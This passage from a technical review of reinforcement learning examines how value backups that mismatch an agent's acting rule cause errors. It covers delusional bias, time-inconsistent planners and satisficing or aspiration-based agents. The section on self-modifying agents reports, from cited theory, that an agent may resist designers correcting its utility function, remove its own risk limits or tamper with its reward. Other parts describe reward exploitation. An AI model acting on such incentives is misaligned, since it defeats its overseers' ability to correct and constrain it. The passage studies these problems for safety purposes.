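where L is the largest loss from drawing one action from π₀ and acting optimally afterwards. The first term is the price of the noise, and has the same form as the earlier bound ε/(1 − γ). In Road or Bridge, αL is the earlier loss of 11 after Bridge. The second term shrinks as α grows, because errors in the estimates matter less if the agent acts on them less often.

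They also prove that reducing α after training never lowers the agent's return. The matched agent in Road or Bridge earns 7.1 with slips and 8 without them. An agent that had ignored the slips during training would earn 10 without them, so planning for noise lowers the return if the noise later goes away.

The guarantee doesn't extend to Gaussian noise around a continuous action. Imagine a robot that throws a ball at two narrow targets, one metre to its left and one metre to its right. If its throws scatter widely enough, its best aim is the midpoint, where it sometimes hits one target or the other. Without the scatter, the same aim always misses both.

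Planning for noise can also make an agent too cautious. Shani and colleagues built a cliff maze with a narrow passage and made 30% of the agent's actions random, because it needs a lot of exploration to find its way through. With that much noise, the best plan is to stay on the near side and collect the small rewards there. Lowering the noise to 10% around the passage improved the matched agents' results but did not help Q-learning.

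Their Atari results are harder to interpret. They chose five games in which one wrong move can end the episode, and trained with 1% random actions. One version updates the value of the executed action, using a target that averages over the noise. The other updates the value of the action the agent chose before the noise was applied. In theory both rank the actions identically, although the gaps between action values in the second are 1 − α times as large. In tests, the second version scored 12,846 on Riverraid against 9,049 for the baseline, a DQN variant, and 2,686 against 1,720 on Frostbite. The first version's scores were within the margins of error of the baseline's in all five games. If matching the backup to the noise explained the gains, both versions should have beaten the baseline. The second version also used a simplified update for which Shani and colleagues could not prove convergence.

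### Choices that no single policy can make

Random exploration restricts the agent in each state separately, so a backup can pick the best permitted behaviour in one state without affecting another. Other restrictions link states together, and a backup that treats each state by itself can then assume a policy the agent cannot follow. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier call this error delusional bias in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*. It can affect a greedy agent with a max backup, even though the backup and acting rule appear to match.

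Their example has four states in a row and no discounting. Moving forward through all of them earns 2 at the end. In the first state, the agent can instead take 0.3, with a 10% chance of jumping to the last state and otherwise ending the task. The agent computes its value estimates from two adjustable weights, θ₁ and θ₂, instead of storing them in a table. Moving forward has an estimated value of 0.8θ₁ in the second state and −θ₁ in the third, while the alternative is worth 0 in both, whatever the weights. The agent therefore moves forward in the second state only if θ₁ is positive and in the third only if θ₁ is negative, so no setting of the weights makes it move forward through all the states.

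The best policy the agent can follow takes the 0.3 and, if it jumps to the last state, collects the 2 there, for an average of 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. Q-learning that takes half its actions at random settles on a policy worth only 0.3. A negative θ₁ makes the third state look valuable, and the backup passes this value to the second state. The update then raises θ₁ to fit the higher value there, but raising θ₁ works against the choice in the third state that the value depends on. The weights settle at a compromise where the agent doesn't take the 2 even when it reaches the last state.

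This differs from ordinary approximation error because the weights can represent the policy worth 0.5, and Lu and colleagues show that Q-learning finds it if they leave out the conflicting updates. Their general solution stores several values for each action, each with the set of weights for which it is valid. When a backup combines values from different states, it discards any combination that no setting of the weights satisfies. They prove that this finds the best policy the agent can follow, given a table for the values and an exact test of which choices are compatible. In small grid worlds where the estimates depended on four or five random features, the standard methods produced policies that got no reward in 9 of 10 trials on the 4 × 4 grid and in all 10 on the 5 × 5 grid. Their methods, which enforce this consistency, came close to the global optimum.

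The compatibility test is quick for linear estimates but NP-hard for neural networks, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Lu and colleagues suggest cheaper approximations, such as checking consistency only within each batch of training data, and Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020) worked on the problem for larger-scale Q-learning. A common check on value estimates is the Bellman error, the difference between the estimates and the result of backing them up once. Lu and colleagues warn that this check can mislead because the standard max backup assumes choices the agent cannot combine. Estimates that are correct for the best achievable policy often have a larger Bellman error than estimates that lead to a worse policy.

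## What goes wrong when an agent mispredicts its own later choices?

The agent in Lu and colleagues' example plans around a policy it cannot follow. An agent can also plan around a policy it could follow but won't, because its acting rule will later select different actions. Economists have studied this same mistake in people since the 1950s, and their terms describe value backups well.

### Naive, sophisticated and committed planners

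Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who weights each future pleasure by how far away it is. Suppose someone gives today's costs and benefits full weight and everything later a weight of 0.6. A chore costs 8 on the day they do it and brings a benefit of 10 the day after. On Monday, a plan to do the chore on Tuesday is worth 0.6 × (10 − 8) = 1.2. On Tuesday the cost has full weight, so doing the chore is worth 0.6 × 10 − 8 = −2, and they put it off. This is called time inconsistency, which means that the best plan at one time is no longer the best later, even though everything has happened as expected.

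Strotz proved that a person of this kind is sure to keep to the plan only if the weights shrink at a constant rate, as in γ, γ², γ³ and so on. With a discount of 0.9 per day, the chore is worth 0.9 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday. Ordinary discounting in reinforcement learning is therefore consistent, but an acting rule left out of the backup can bring the inconsistency back, and so can some measures of risk and limits on total harm.

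A person who doesn't notice the problem makes a new plan each day and breaks it the next. Strotz called such people spendthrifts, and later economists called them naive. A sophisticated planner predicts their later choices correctly and looks for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". A committed planner makes the original plan binding, for example by joining a savings scheme that is hard to leave. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) distinguishes naive from sophisticated agents by comparing an agent's true bias towards the present with the bias it believes it has. A sophisticated agent knows its true bias, while a naive agent believes it has none.

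A reinforcement learning agent's value estimates assume a policy for its later choices, and that prediction can be wrong if the agent follows a different policy. A naive planner uses a max backup, which assumes it will later take the highest-valued action, but acts by some other rule. A sophisticated planner uses a backup that matches the policy it follows. A committed planner keeps the max backup and changes its policy so that it does take the highest-valued action.

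### A task abandoned halfway

Suppose a maintenance robot can stay at its base, for a reward of 0, or set out to do a repair, for a reward of −2. Once at the site, it can turn back, for a reward of 0, or do the repair, which is the last step and gives a reward of 10. The repair carries an immediate 5% risk of an accident, which the rewards leave out. The robot takes the highest-valued action whose immediate risk is at most 1%. There is no discounting.

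| Planner | Assumption about the last step | Value of setting out | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (max backup) | The robot will do the repair, because it pays most | −2 + 10 = 8 | It sets out, refuses the repair and ends at −2 |
| Sophisticated (matched backup) | The robot will refuse | −2 + 0 = −2 | It stays at its base and ends at 0 |
| Committed (max backup, limit lifted after the start) | The robot will do the repair | −2 + 10 = 8 | It does the repair, ends at 8 and takes the 5% risk |

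The naive robot may never learn from this. If its estimate of 10 for the repair came from a simulator or human demonstrations, the estimate stays at 10, because the robot never does the repair itself. The max backup passes the 10 back to the decision to set out, so a robot that gets the same job every morning loses 2 every day. Sarsa would correct the mistake after some trips, since its target uses the action the robot actually takes at the site.

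A partly correct prediction may not keep the robot from setting out. If the backup assigns probability q to the robot refusing, the estimated value of setting out is −2 + 10(1 − q), which is positive for any q below 0.8. A robot that always refuses, but whose backup uses q = 0.75, still sets out because the estimated value is 0.5.

A robot with no mismatch can also turn back. Suppose the risk varies from trip to trip, exceeds the limit half the time, and can be measured only at the site. Setting out is then worth −2 + 5 = 3, and a matched robot sets out every time and abandons half its trips. To detect a mismatch, a designer has to compare the robot's actual completion rate with the rate assumed in its value estimates.

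*Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (2014) describes abandonment as working on the early phases of a task and then quitting in the middle. In the economic models, this wastes effort. For a robot, the half-finished state can also be dangerous. Suppose that starting a repair involves switching off a cooling pump, and that leaving the pump off creates a 20% chance of an accident the next day. Never starting carries no risk, and finishing carries 5%. The robot's rule allows it to switch off the pump and then leave, since neither action does immediate harm. It blocks only the repair, which by then is safer than leaving. The robot can therefore create a 20% risk through actions that each obey the 1% limit.

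One remedy is to make the agent finish. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) represents a task as a graph in which each step toward a goal takes effort, and a designer can sometimes help the agent by removing options. Fomin and Strømme (2019), in *Time-inconsistent Planning*, study how hard it is to find which parts of the graph to remove so that a present-biased agent stays motivated to the end. For the repair robot, this would mean removing the option to turn back, or lifting the risk limit once the robot has set out. Either change makes the robot take the 5% risk that the limit was meant to prevent, and stops it from reacting if the risk at the site turns out to be, for instance, 50%. Strotz similarly thought that uncertainty about what they will want and what opportunities they will have keeps people from binding themselves more often.

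If the limit reflects what the designer wants, the sophisticated robot is the better design. It gives up the 8 but keeps the limit and never reaches the dangerous halfway state.

### Planners that search ahead

Many robot controllers and game programs choose each action by searching a few steps ahead in a model of the environment. They give each candidate plan the score

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^{H−1}r_{H−1} + γ^H V(s_H),

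where H is the number of steps the search covers and V estimates the return after that. The agent executes the first action of the best plan and then searches again. V therefore includes a prediction about the agent's later choices, and the correct prediction is that the agent will keep searching.

*How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) studies programs that choose actions by search but update their values from the stored estimates instead of the values the search found. In one of its examples, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the search looks two steps ahead. One action earns 1.9 and leads to a state A, after which all rewards are 0. The stored estimate for A is wrongly −10, and all other estimates are 0. The other action earns 1 at every step forever, so the optimal value of the start is 10, but the two-step search rates both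 actions at 1.9. Suppose the program picks the action that leads to A.

The search has found that the agent can move on from A to a state with an estimate of 0, so the search correctly values A at 0. If the program updates the start with A's stored estimate of −10, it gets 1.9 + 0.9 × (−10) = −7.1, and the error at the start grows from 10 to 17.1. If it uses the search's value for A, it gets 1.9, and the error falls to 8.1.

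In general, if the search is h steps deep and the update adds up m rewards before using a stored estimate, one update can multiply the largest error by up to γ^m + γ^h, which can exceed 1. Using the search's own values reduces the factor to γ^h. In grid worlds with a discount of 0.97, the programs that ignored the search's values needed up to about ten times as many simulator calls to converge. They still converged when there was no noise, and Efroni and colleagues did not prove that such programs can fail to converge. They suggest that using the search's values in updates could improve AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program.

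Getting the search's values takes no extra computation at states where the agent has just searched. But most robot controllers learn by replaying stored experience, so they would have to run a new search for every replayed step. Instead, they usually learn the values of an actor, a network that outputs an action directly. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, call the resulting gap between the planner and the actor "actor divergence". If the planner is better than the actor, the agent makes the opposite mistake to the naive robot's. Its values are too low, so it may turn down a task it would have finished.

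Sikchi and colleagues' method, LOOP, reduces the gap by keeping the planner's actions close to the actor's. On a simulated walking robot, this brought the planner and actor closer together, and learning went poorly without it. They also tried a value function that evaluates the past behaviour stored in memory, but it performed poorly because that behaviour was far from optimal.

Searching ahead makes value errors less harmful, because real rewards replace part of the estimate. With γ = 0.99 and a three-step search, Sikchi and colleagues' bound on the loss from a given value error is about a third of the bound for a greedy agent, although errors in the model add further loss. In a version of LOOP for safety, the planner also rejects plans whose predicted harm within the search exceeds a limit. With a two-step search, this planner would keep the repair robot at its base, because the plan would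 include the repair, which would exceed the limit. With a one-step search, the plan would end before the repair, and V would estimate the repair's value instead. If V did not account for the limit, the robot would set out.

### Measuring the mismatch

Lin and colleagues examined TD-MPC2, a widely used planner of this kind. To measure how far its value estimates exceeded the actor's own returns, they ran the actor alone for 100 episodes and compared its average return with the estimates at the starting states. The excess was smallest, at 15%, for a one-legged hopper with 4 action dimensions. It was 231% for a dog with 36 action dimensions. For a humanoid with 61, it was 746% on a sliding task and 2,159%, the largest excess, on a running task.

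A greedy agent would visit a state it overestimates and discover the error, but the planner seldom does. Lin and colleagues show with a small example that the uncorrected estimate can mislead the planner later, when it starts from a different state. They also prove a bound on how far the planner and the actor can diverge during training, which they admit is loose. With γ = 0.99 and a three-step search, the bound allows the gap to grow 66-fold in each round of training, so it doesn't show that the gap actually grows.

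They trained the actor to prefer actions the planner would take and left the planner unchanged, because they expected limits on the planner to harm exploration. The change took fewer than ten lines of code. They tested it on 21 tasks, with three or five random seeds each. The overestimation fell sharply on the four tasks where they measured it, and the average score on the more complex humanoid tasks more than doubled. The average gain was slight on the other tasks, which use dogs and simpler humanoids. An actor that only imitated the planner did almost as well on the two tasks where they tried it. This suggests much of the benefit came from keeping the actor to actions the agent had already tried.

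More recent work separates the two sources of error. Ye and Elsheikh (2026), in *DPMPC*, write the error in V as

(V − V_actor) + (V_actor − V_planner).

A value estimate can be wrong because of estimation error or because it assumes the wrong policy. The second error disappears when the actor and the planner match. Ye and Elsheikh tested two methods, BMPC and BOOM, that already train the actor to imitate the planner. On the humanoid running task, BMPC's values were still off by 76% after two million steps, and BOOM's by 29%. Ye and Elsheikh blame the actor's bell-shaped distribution over actions. If a planner sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, a single bell curve can't represent both choices. They replaced the bell curve with a more flexible distribution and got more accurate values. But the 76% and 29% include both kinds of error, so they don't show how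 much came from the mismatch.

Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, argue that bringing the actor and the planner together solves only part of the problem. They made three changes to Lin and colleagues' method. In one, the backup includes up to three rewards that the planner collected and only then relies on the actor's value, so less of the target depends on the wrong policy. The average score rose from 98 to 387 on a difficult balancing task but fell from 852 to 658 on the running task. The results also varied widely between seeds.

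### Agents that can change their own policy

An agent that can rewrite its own program has to predict what the new program will do. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model an agent whose every action both does something in the world and installs the policy for the next step. The agent can also change its utility function, which scores what happens much as a reward does. Suppose the current policy is π and an action installs π′. The value of that action could be the average of either

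u + γV_π(next) or u + γV_π′(next),

where u is the score under the current utility function.

Everitt and colleagues call an agent that uses V_π ignorant. It is a naive planner, because it assumes that its current policy will continue whatever policy it installs. They prove that it gives the same value to two actions that differ only in the policy they install, so it may install a harmful policy by accident. They call an agent that uses V_π′ realistic, and it corresponds to a sophisticated planner. If it starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs also acts optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations the agent reaches. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for agents that change themselves only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues' theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

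A hedonistic agent scores each future with the utility function it will have by then, so it does best by installing a function that gives everything the top score. In one example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it do this by typing a command instead of a move. A realistic agent would not use the bug, because it predicts that it would then stop trying to win, which its current utility function scores badly. The theorem doesn't rule out a realistic agent tampering with the chessboard program that reports the wins.

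An agent that accurately predicts its own later choices protects whatever goal it has, even a wrong one. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent would resist designers who tried to correct its utility function. It might also switch off its exploration, because random actions usually lower its expected utility.

The same reasoning applies to the repair robot's risk limit. The matched robot expects 0 with the limit and 8 without it, so it would have an incentive to remove the limit if it could. The naive robot expects 8 either way, so it has no such incentive. The matched robot's incentive would disappear if the rewards included an accident penalty above 160, because 5% of that penalty would outweigh the gain of 8. But a designer who could set that penalty correctly would have less need for the limit.

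## What happens when a satisficing agent uses a maximiser's values?

A satisficing agent looks for an option that is good enough and stops when it finds one. Herbert Simon introduced the idea in the 1950s to describe people and animals, who rarely have the time or information to find the best option. In his account, an option is good enough if it reaches their aspiration level. According to *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), a maximiser aims for a single best option, while a satisficer aims for a range of acceptable outcomes and changes its behaviour once it reaches that range.

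### Why settle for good enough?

Much of the research on satisficing in reinforcement learning aims at faster learning. Michel (2024), in *Algorithms for Satisficing in Reinforcement Learning*, studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among slot machines and counts a loss only when a machine's average payout is below a chosen level. One algorithm plays the machine with the best average so far if that average reaches the level, and otherwise picks at random. If some machine's true average is above the level, the expected total loss stays below a fixed bound however long the agent plays. Standard algorithms have no such bound because they keep returning to worse machines to check them. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) attributes a similar result for Markov decision processes to later work. But Michel's agent still plays the machine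 that looks best, so the level reduces exploration without making the agent seek a lower payout.

The safety motive for satisficing is that a reward function is usually an imperfect stand-in for what the designer wants, so an agent that maximises it may earn reward in ways the designer never intended. *Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (Dumas, 2023) gives the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that circled to collect bonuses instead of racing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable maximiser of a stand-in reward causes a catastrophe unless an astronomical amount of information went into specifying that reward. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for limiting how strongly general-purpose AI systems optimise, partly because nobody can tell in advance at what point more optimisation starts to do harm.

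Whether an agent that needs only ten apples stops at ten depends on what its value estimates assume about its later choices, even though it has no obvious reason to strip the orchard.

### A two-step example

Suppose an agent takes two steps, without discounting, and chooses a reward of 0, 5 or 10 at each. Its aspiration is 10. It computes action values with a max backup, then picks uniformly at random among the actions with a value of at least 10.

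At the first step the values are 10, 15 and 20, because the backup assumes that the agent will take the 10 at the second step. All three actions pass, so the agent collects 5 on average. At the second step the values are 0, 5 and 10, and only the 10 passes. The agent therefore averages 15 in total and always takes the highest reward at the second step. If that reward came from a flaw in the reward function, the agent would exploit the flaw every time.

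The values are accurate here because the agent does take the reward of 10 used to calculate them, but they are inaccurate in longer tasks. With ten steps, every action passes until the last step, so the agent picks at random nine times and collects an average total of 9 × 5 + 10 = 55. A first action with a reward of 0 has an estimated value of 90, but the agent collects an average of only 50 afterwards.

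The problem arises partly because the agent applies its full aspiration again at each step. It could instead subtract the reward it has already received, which would make the remaining aspiration part of the state.

| First reward | Remaining aspiration | Second rewards that pass | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 and 10 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0, 5 and 10 | 15 |

The average return falls to 12.5. But an agent that took 0 at the first step must still take the maximum, 10, at the second. Over all three cases, the agent takes the 10 at the second step 61% of the time, compared with 33% for an agent choosing at random.

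The max backup still values the first actions at 10, 15 and 20, although the agent now collects 10, 12.5 and 15. The errors do no harm in this example because all three actions would also pass with accurate values. The agent uses the maximiser's value to check whether it can still meet its aspiration, and then uses the remaining aspiration to choose actions good enough to meet it.

This stops working when outcomes are random. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a good state, where the agent can choose 0, 10 or 20, or a bad state, where it gets 0. The max backup values the action at 10, so the agent accepts it. In the good state, 10 and 20 both meet the remaining aspiration, and the agent collects 15 on average. Its overall average is therefore 7.5, which is below the aspiration. The estimate of 10 is correct only if the agent always takes the 20 in the good state to offset the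 0 in the bad one. A matched backup would value the action at 7.5, so the agent would reject it.

### Aiming for an average

Satisficing has another problem that accurate values would not fix. "At least 10" doesn't rule out 20, so a maximiser also counts as a satisficer. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* (Dumas and Heitzig, 2023) quotes Stuart Armstrong's objection that a satisficer able to improve itself can easily reach its goal by turning itself into a maximiser. The paper therefore studies agents whose expected return should equal an aspiration ℵ (aleph), so an agent that collects too much on average also fails. Heitzig explains in the comments on the post that the goal concerns the average over many trials, and that the probability of hitting the target exactly doesn't matter. In the two-step example, an agent can meet an aspiration of 10 by taking 5 twice or by tossing a coin between totals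 of 0 and 20.

Their simplest method is local relative aspiration. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how far up the range of action values the agent aims in every state:

ℵ(s) = min_b Q(s, b) + λ [max_b Q(s, b) − min_b Q(s, b)].

With λ = 1 the agent maximises, and with λ = 0 it minimises. If some action has exactly the value ℵ(s), the agent takes it. Otherwise it chooses randomly between the actions with the closest values above and below ℵ(s), with probabilities that make the average value equal ℵ(s).

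The backup replaces the maximum in Q-learning's target with ℵ(s′), so the target becomes r + γℵ(s′). This matches the acting rule, because ℵ(s′) is the average value of the actions the agent will choose in s′. The operator is a non-expansion, so there is one fixed point for each λ, and Dumas and Heitzig report a proof that Q-learning converges to it.

In the two-step example, an agent with λ = 0.5 gets exactly the total it aims for. At the second step it aims for 5 and takes the action with reward 5. The backup passes this 5 back, so the first actions are worth 5, 10 and 15. At the first step the agent aims for 10 and again takes the action with reward 5, so its total is 10 on every trip.

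A designer can't count on this in other tasks, because the return is a linear function of λ only if the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next. Dumas and Heitzig give an example in which the agent can end the task with a return of 0 or move on to a second state, where it can get 20 or 0. In the second state it averages 20λ. In the first, it aims for a fraction λ of that, so it moves on with probability λ, and its expected return is 20λ². With λ = 0.5 it averages 5, a quarter of the maximum. If there were ten such choices in a row, it would average about 0.02 with λ = 0.5, and it would need a λ of about 0.93 to average half the maximum.

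The designer could search for the right λ separately in every environment. Without that search, the designer knows only that an agent with λ below 1 does not fully maximise, and Dumas and Heitzig point out that it might come close enough to try to exploit the reward. A fixed λ can also add needless randomness. In another of their examples, the agent could collect its aspiration of 2 for certain by aiming for the top of the range at the first step and the bottom at the second, but a fixed λ makes it choose at random at both steps.

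### Passing the aspiration from step to step

To target a return directly, the designer has to give the agent a starting aspiration and a rule for updating it. Dumas and Heitzig use the term "hard update" for subtracting the reward already received, with an adjustment for discounting:

ℵ_{t+1} = (ℵ_t − r_{t+1})/γ.

The agent then mixes actions so that their average value equals the new aspiration. This guarantees the right expected return if the aspiration always stays feasible, meaning between the lowest and highest action values in the current state, but luck can push it outside that range. In their example, an agent with an aspiration of 10 and no discounting reaches a state on half its trips where its return is already 15. Its remaining aspiration is −5, but it has no way to give reward back. On its other trips it receives 1 first and then takes a reward of 9, for a total of 10. Its average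 return is 12.5 because it aims for exactly 10 on every trip and doesn't allow for the trips on which it overshoots. The average was also 12.5 in the two-step satisficing example, but there the cause was that the agent was free to take more than it needed.

Aspiration rescaling prevents this by aiming higher in states that offer more and lower in states that offer less. It needs two further estimates for each action. Q_lo(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes a, then takes the lowest-valued action in the next state and follows its usual policy from there. Q_hi(s, a) is the same with the highest-valued action. The agent first computes how far up this range its estimate for the chosen action lies,

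λ_{t+1} = [Q(s, a) − Q_lo(s, a)] / [Q_hi(s, a) − Q_lo(s, a)],

and then applies this fraction to whichever next state s′ it reaches:

ℵ_{t+1} = min_b Q(s′, b) + λ_{t+1} [max_b Q(s′, b) − min_b Q(s′, b)].

The new aspiration is feasible because it lies within the range for s′. For example, suppose an action gives no immediate reward and is equally likely to lead to a state with values from 0 to 20 or one with values from 0 to 4, so Q_lo is 0 and Q_hi is 12. An agent with an aspiration of 6 for this action gets λ = 0.5 and aims for 10 in the first state and 2 in the second, which average 6. A hard update would set the aspiration to 6 in both states, but the second state can give at most 4, so the average would be only 5.

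Dumas proves that this works in general. The immediate reward plus the average lower end of the possible next states' ranges is Q_lo, and the immediate reward plus the average upper end is Q_hi. The value a fixed fraction of the way between them is Q(s, a), the agent's target return.

The same algebra shows why these values are hard to learn. If the table gave the action a value of 3 instead of 6, λ would be 0.25, and the agent would aim for 5 and 1 and collect 3 on average. Any value from 0 to 12 is accurate for the agent that acts on it. The target's average equals the value already in the table, so on average the backup would not move an estimate of 3 towards 6. This is an extreme case of the self-fulfilling estimates in the stay-or-leave task.

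Dumas and Heitzig also add a smoothing parameter μ to keep the agent from alternating between maximising and minimising. This parameter moves the λ in the backup towards the λ of the previous step. In their algorithm the agent still acts on the unsmoothed aspiration, so smoothing brings back a small mismatch.

### What the experiments found

Dumas and Heitzig tested neural-network versions of these methods in three small tasks. In the bandit task, the agent chooses repeatedly among options with noisy payouts. In the boat-racing gridworld, it gets 3 for entering an arrow tile in the arrow's direction and −1 for any other move. In the empty grid, it gets a single reward for reaching the far corner, and the more steps it takes, the smaller the reward. They scaled the rewards so that a maximiser would get 1, and averaged most results over ten training runs.

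The results for a fixed λ were close to what the theory predicts. The return rose linearly with λ in the bandit task, where actions don't affect the next state, and roughly quadratically in the boat race. In the empty grid it also looked quadratic, but with a lot of noise and a drop at λ = 1, where the method is ordinary DQN. DQN was itself unstable in this environment.

Aspiration rescaling did worse than the simpler hard updates. In the bandit task its value estimates started too low, which made the agent too pessimistic about what it could achieve, as expected if low estimates can be self-confirming. Dumas and Heitzig corrected for this by adding the difference between the current aspiration and the estimated value of the chosen action to the next aspiration. The agent then chose maximising actions at the start of each episode, whatever its target was, and overshot. Later in training it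 began to avoid reward towards the end of the episode, and its average return came down to the target. Judged only by average return, this would look like a success, but the agent was still maximising in the early steps, which the method was meant to prevent.

They then blended the two updates with a parameter ρ, where 0 means a hard update and 1 means rescaling. They measured how far the average returns were from ten target aspirations. A small ρ was crucial for good results, but the effect of smoothing was hard to predict.

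Their explanation is that the methods need different levels of accuracy in the value estimates. Q-learning only has to rank the best action first. Hard updates also need accurate values, but can partly recover from an error because an agent that has collected too much can stop collecting. Rescaling doesn't use the reward actually received, so it needs Q, Q_lo and Q_hi all to be close to their true values. The agent learns all three together, and each depends on the others and on the current policy.

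A later variant supports this explanation. It trains two agents separately, one with a low λ and one with a higher λ, and uses their values as the ends of the range. Since neither agent's training depends on the aspiration, the designer can change the aspiration without retraining. After 100,000 steps in the bandit and boat-racing tasks, both agents had settled on their final policies, but their value estimates were still too low. Another 900,000 steps didn't change the results with hard updates, but improved the results with rescaling to match them. A designer who monitors only the agents' behaviour may therefore think training is finished while the values are still too inaccurate for rescaling.

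The variant performed poorly in the empty grid. Dumas and Heitzig suspect that the low-λ agent mostly learned to stay in the starting corner while the other learned to reach the exit, so the two experienced different states. They suggest training both on the states that the combined agent visits, but had not tested this. They describe the results, which came from a two-month internship, as preliminary.

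### Propagating aspirations with a known model

An agent with a correct model of its environment can calculate the ranges instead of learning them. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) proves that such an agent can meet its aspiration on average if the aspiration is feasible at the start. The proof assumes that the model has finitely many states and actions, that the agent can observe the current state, and that the agent never returns to a state it has left.

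When there is a single quantity to control, the agent first chooses two reference policies, such as the ones that minimise and maximise the total. Working backwards from the end of the task, it calculates the total each policy would collect from every state and after every action. The two totals give each state and each action a range. The agent can then consider any action. If its aspiration lies within that action's range, it can take the action and keep the aspiration. If not, it moves the aspiration to the nearest end of the range and compensates by mixing in a second action that misses the original aspiration on the other side. After acting, it rescales the aspiration to the range of the next state, as in aspiration rescaling.

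Because the reference policies are fixed, the ranges don't depend on what the agent currently believes about its own behaviour, so the self-fulfilling estimates disappear. Unlike the satisficer, the agent never assumes that it will maximise later. It uses the maximiser's value only as an upper limit on what it could still collect, and the aspiration it passes on determines what it will try to collect. The gamble that left the satisficer with 7.5 therefore causes no problem. The gamble's range is 0 to 10, so an agent with an aspiration of 10 for it aims for 20 in the good state, and one with an aspiration of 5 aims for 10.

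The guarantee doesn't exclude extreme actions. In the two-step example, the agent can take any of the three rewards first and then whatever brings the total to exactly 10, so if it takes 0 first, it has to take the maximum at the second step. More moderate reference policies help. Suppose the low policy tosses a coin between 0 and 5 at each step and the high policy tosses a coin between 5 and 10. The range at the second step is then 2.5 to 7.5. An agent that takes 0 first aims for 7.5 at the second step, so it takes the maximum only half the time, and it makes up the difference by sometimes taking 10 at the first step instead. It could also take 5 at both steps and never take the maximum.

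Many policies meet the same aspiration, and Dima and colleagues see this freedom as a safety advantage. The agent can prefer actions that keep the total from varying much, avoid side effects or resemble what a trusted person would do. They suggest using these criteria to weight a random choice, because maximising any of them could bring back the original problem. The method can also control several quantities at once, such as the number of apples bought and the money spent.

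If the designer asks for "at least 10" instead of a single number, the aspiration is a range from 10 up to the maximum. The agent starts out as a satisficer, but its range can shrink as it moves from state to state and may end up excluding the maximum. Dima and colleagues note that such an agent avoids maximising in more situations than an ordinary satisficer.

The paper suggests that an agent without a model of its environment could learn the reference values, for example with Expected Sarsa, and describes early experiments with a single quantity as promising. The proof wouldn't cover errors in the learned values, though, and the aspiration-based Q-learning experiments suggest that such errors matter a great deal.

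### Capping the backup instead of the choice

Other methods combine satisficing with a maximiser's goals. Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, keep DQN's max backup but explore with a satisficing rule. The agent explores more widely while its recent returns are below a target, such as balancing a pole for 195 of 200 steps. Once it reaches the target, the aspiration in each state becomes the highest action value, so the rule favours the action a maximiser would take. The mismatch does little harm because the rule is used only to gather experience. Over 100 simulations of the pole-balancing task, the method had higher average returns than DQN with ε-greedy exploration.

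The reverse combination puts the satisficing in the backup and leaves the acting rule alone. Çiftçi (2025), in *Sat-EnQ*, limits how much a next state can be worth:

target = r + γ min{max_b Q(s′, b), B(s′) + m}.

B(s′) is a running estimate of the returns the agent has achieved so far, and m is a small margin. The backup therefore assumes that the agent will do at most slightly better than it has done before. But the agent acts ε-greedily, so it tries to get as much as it can. The cap can hide differences between actions. If two actions lead to states worth 12 and 20 and the cap for both states is 10, the agent can't tell which action is better.

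The cap is also temporary. Four small networks learn with it, and a larger network then learns to reproduce their average. Çiftçi trains this larger network further with Double DQN and no cap. The finished agent is an ordinary maximiser that takes the action with the highest value. The cap is meant to prevent early overestimates from destabilising training.

Çiftçi measured returns, how much they varied between runs, and how often training failed. On the pole-balancing task, Sat-EnQ averaged 354 against DQN's 249, and none of its runs failed, compared with half of DQN's. On a slippery 8 × 8 grid, Sat-EnQ succeeded 85% of the time and DQN 5%. But on Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-part pendulum and success is rare at first, Sat-EnQ got the minimum score of −500 in every run, while DQN succeeded 95% of the time. Çiftçi's explanation is that the cautious updates kept the agent from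 discovering rare rewards. The cap could do this directly. If every episode so far has failed, B approaches the return of a failed episode in every state, and the backup can't produce a much higher value.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from lower values. The training loss has an extra term that Çiftçi describes as discouraging values above the cap, but the printed formula penalises values below it, which would push them up. Half the runs without the satisficing part failed, so that part does seem to matter in some form. None of the experiments tested whether the agent avoids exploiting a flawed reward.

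Limiting the reward doesn't reliably prevent exploitation either. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, with an extra reward for relieving simulated needs that was capped at a total of 0.75 per episode. Some agents also had an action that reset their needs directly. In all 200 task layouts Metoyer checked, at the settings used with this action, solving the task earned more reward than an agent could get without solving it. Even so, agents with the reset action learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The cap made exploitation worse than solving the task, but the learning algorithm still usually failed to find the better strategy. When Metoyer deducted 0.1 from the reward for each reset in one of the settings, the agents learned the task in every run.

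## What happens when actions are sampled near a trusted policy?

A designer can limit how far an agent departs from a trusted base policy, such as human demonstrations or a pretrained model, instead of limiting how much reward it aims for, as satisficing does. The agent then samples from the actions the base policy might take, but favours those with high value estimates. Its later choices will usually be better than the base policy's and worse than a maximiser's, so neither policy's values match the reward it will collect.

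### The quantilizer

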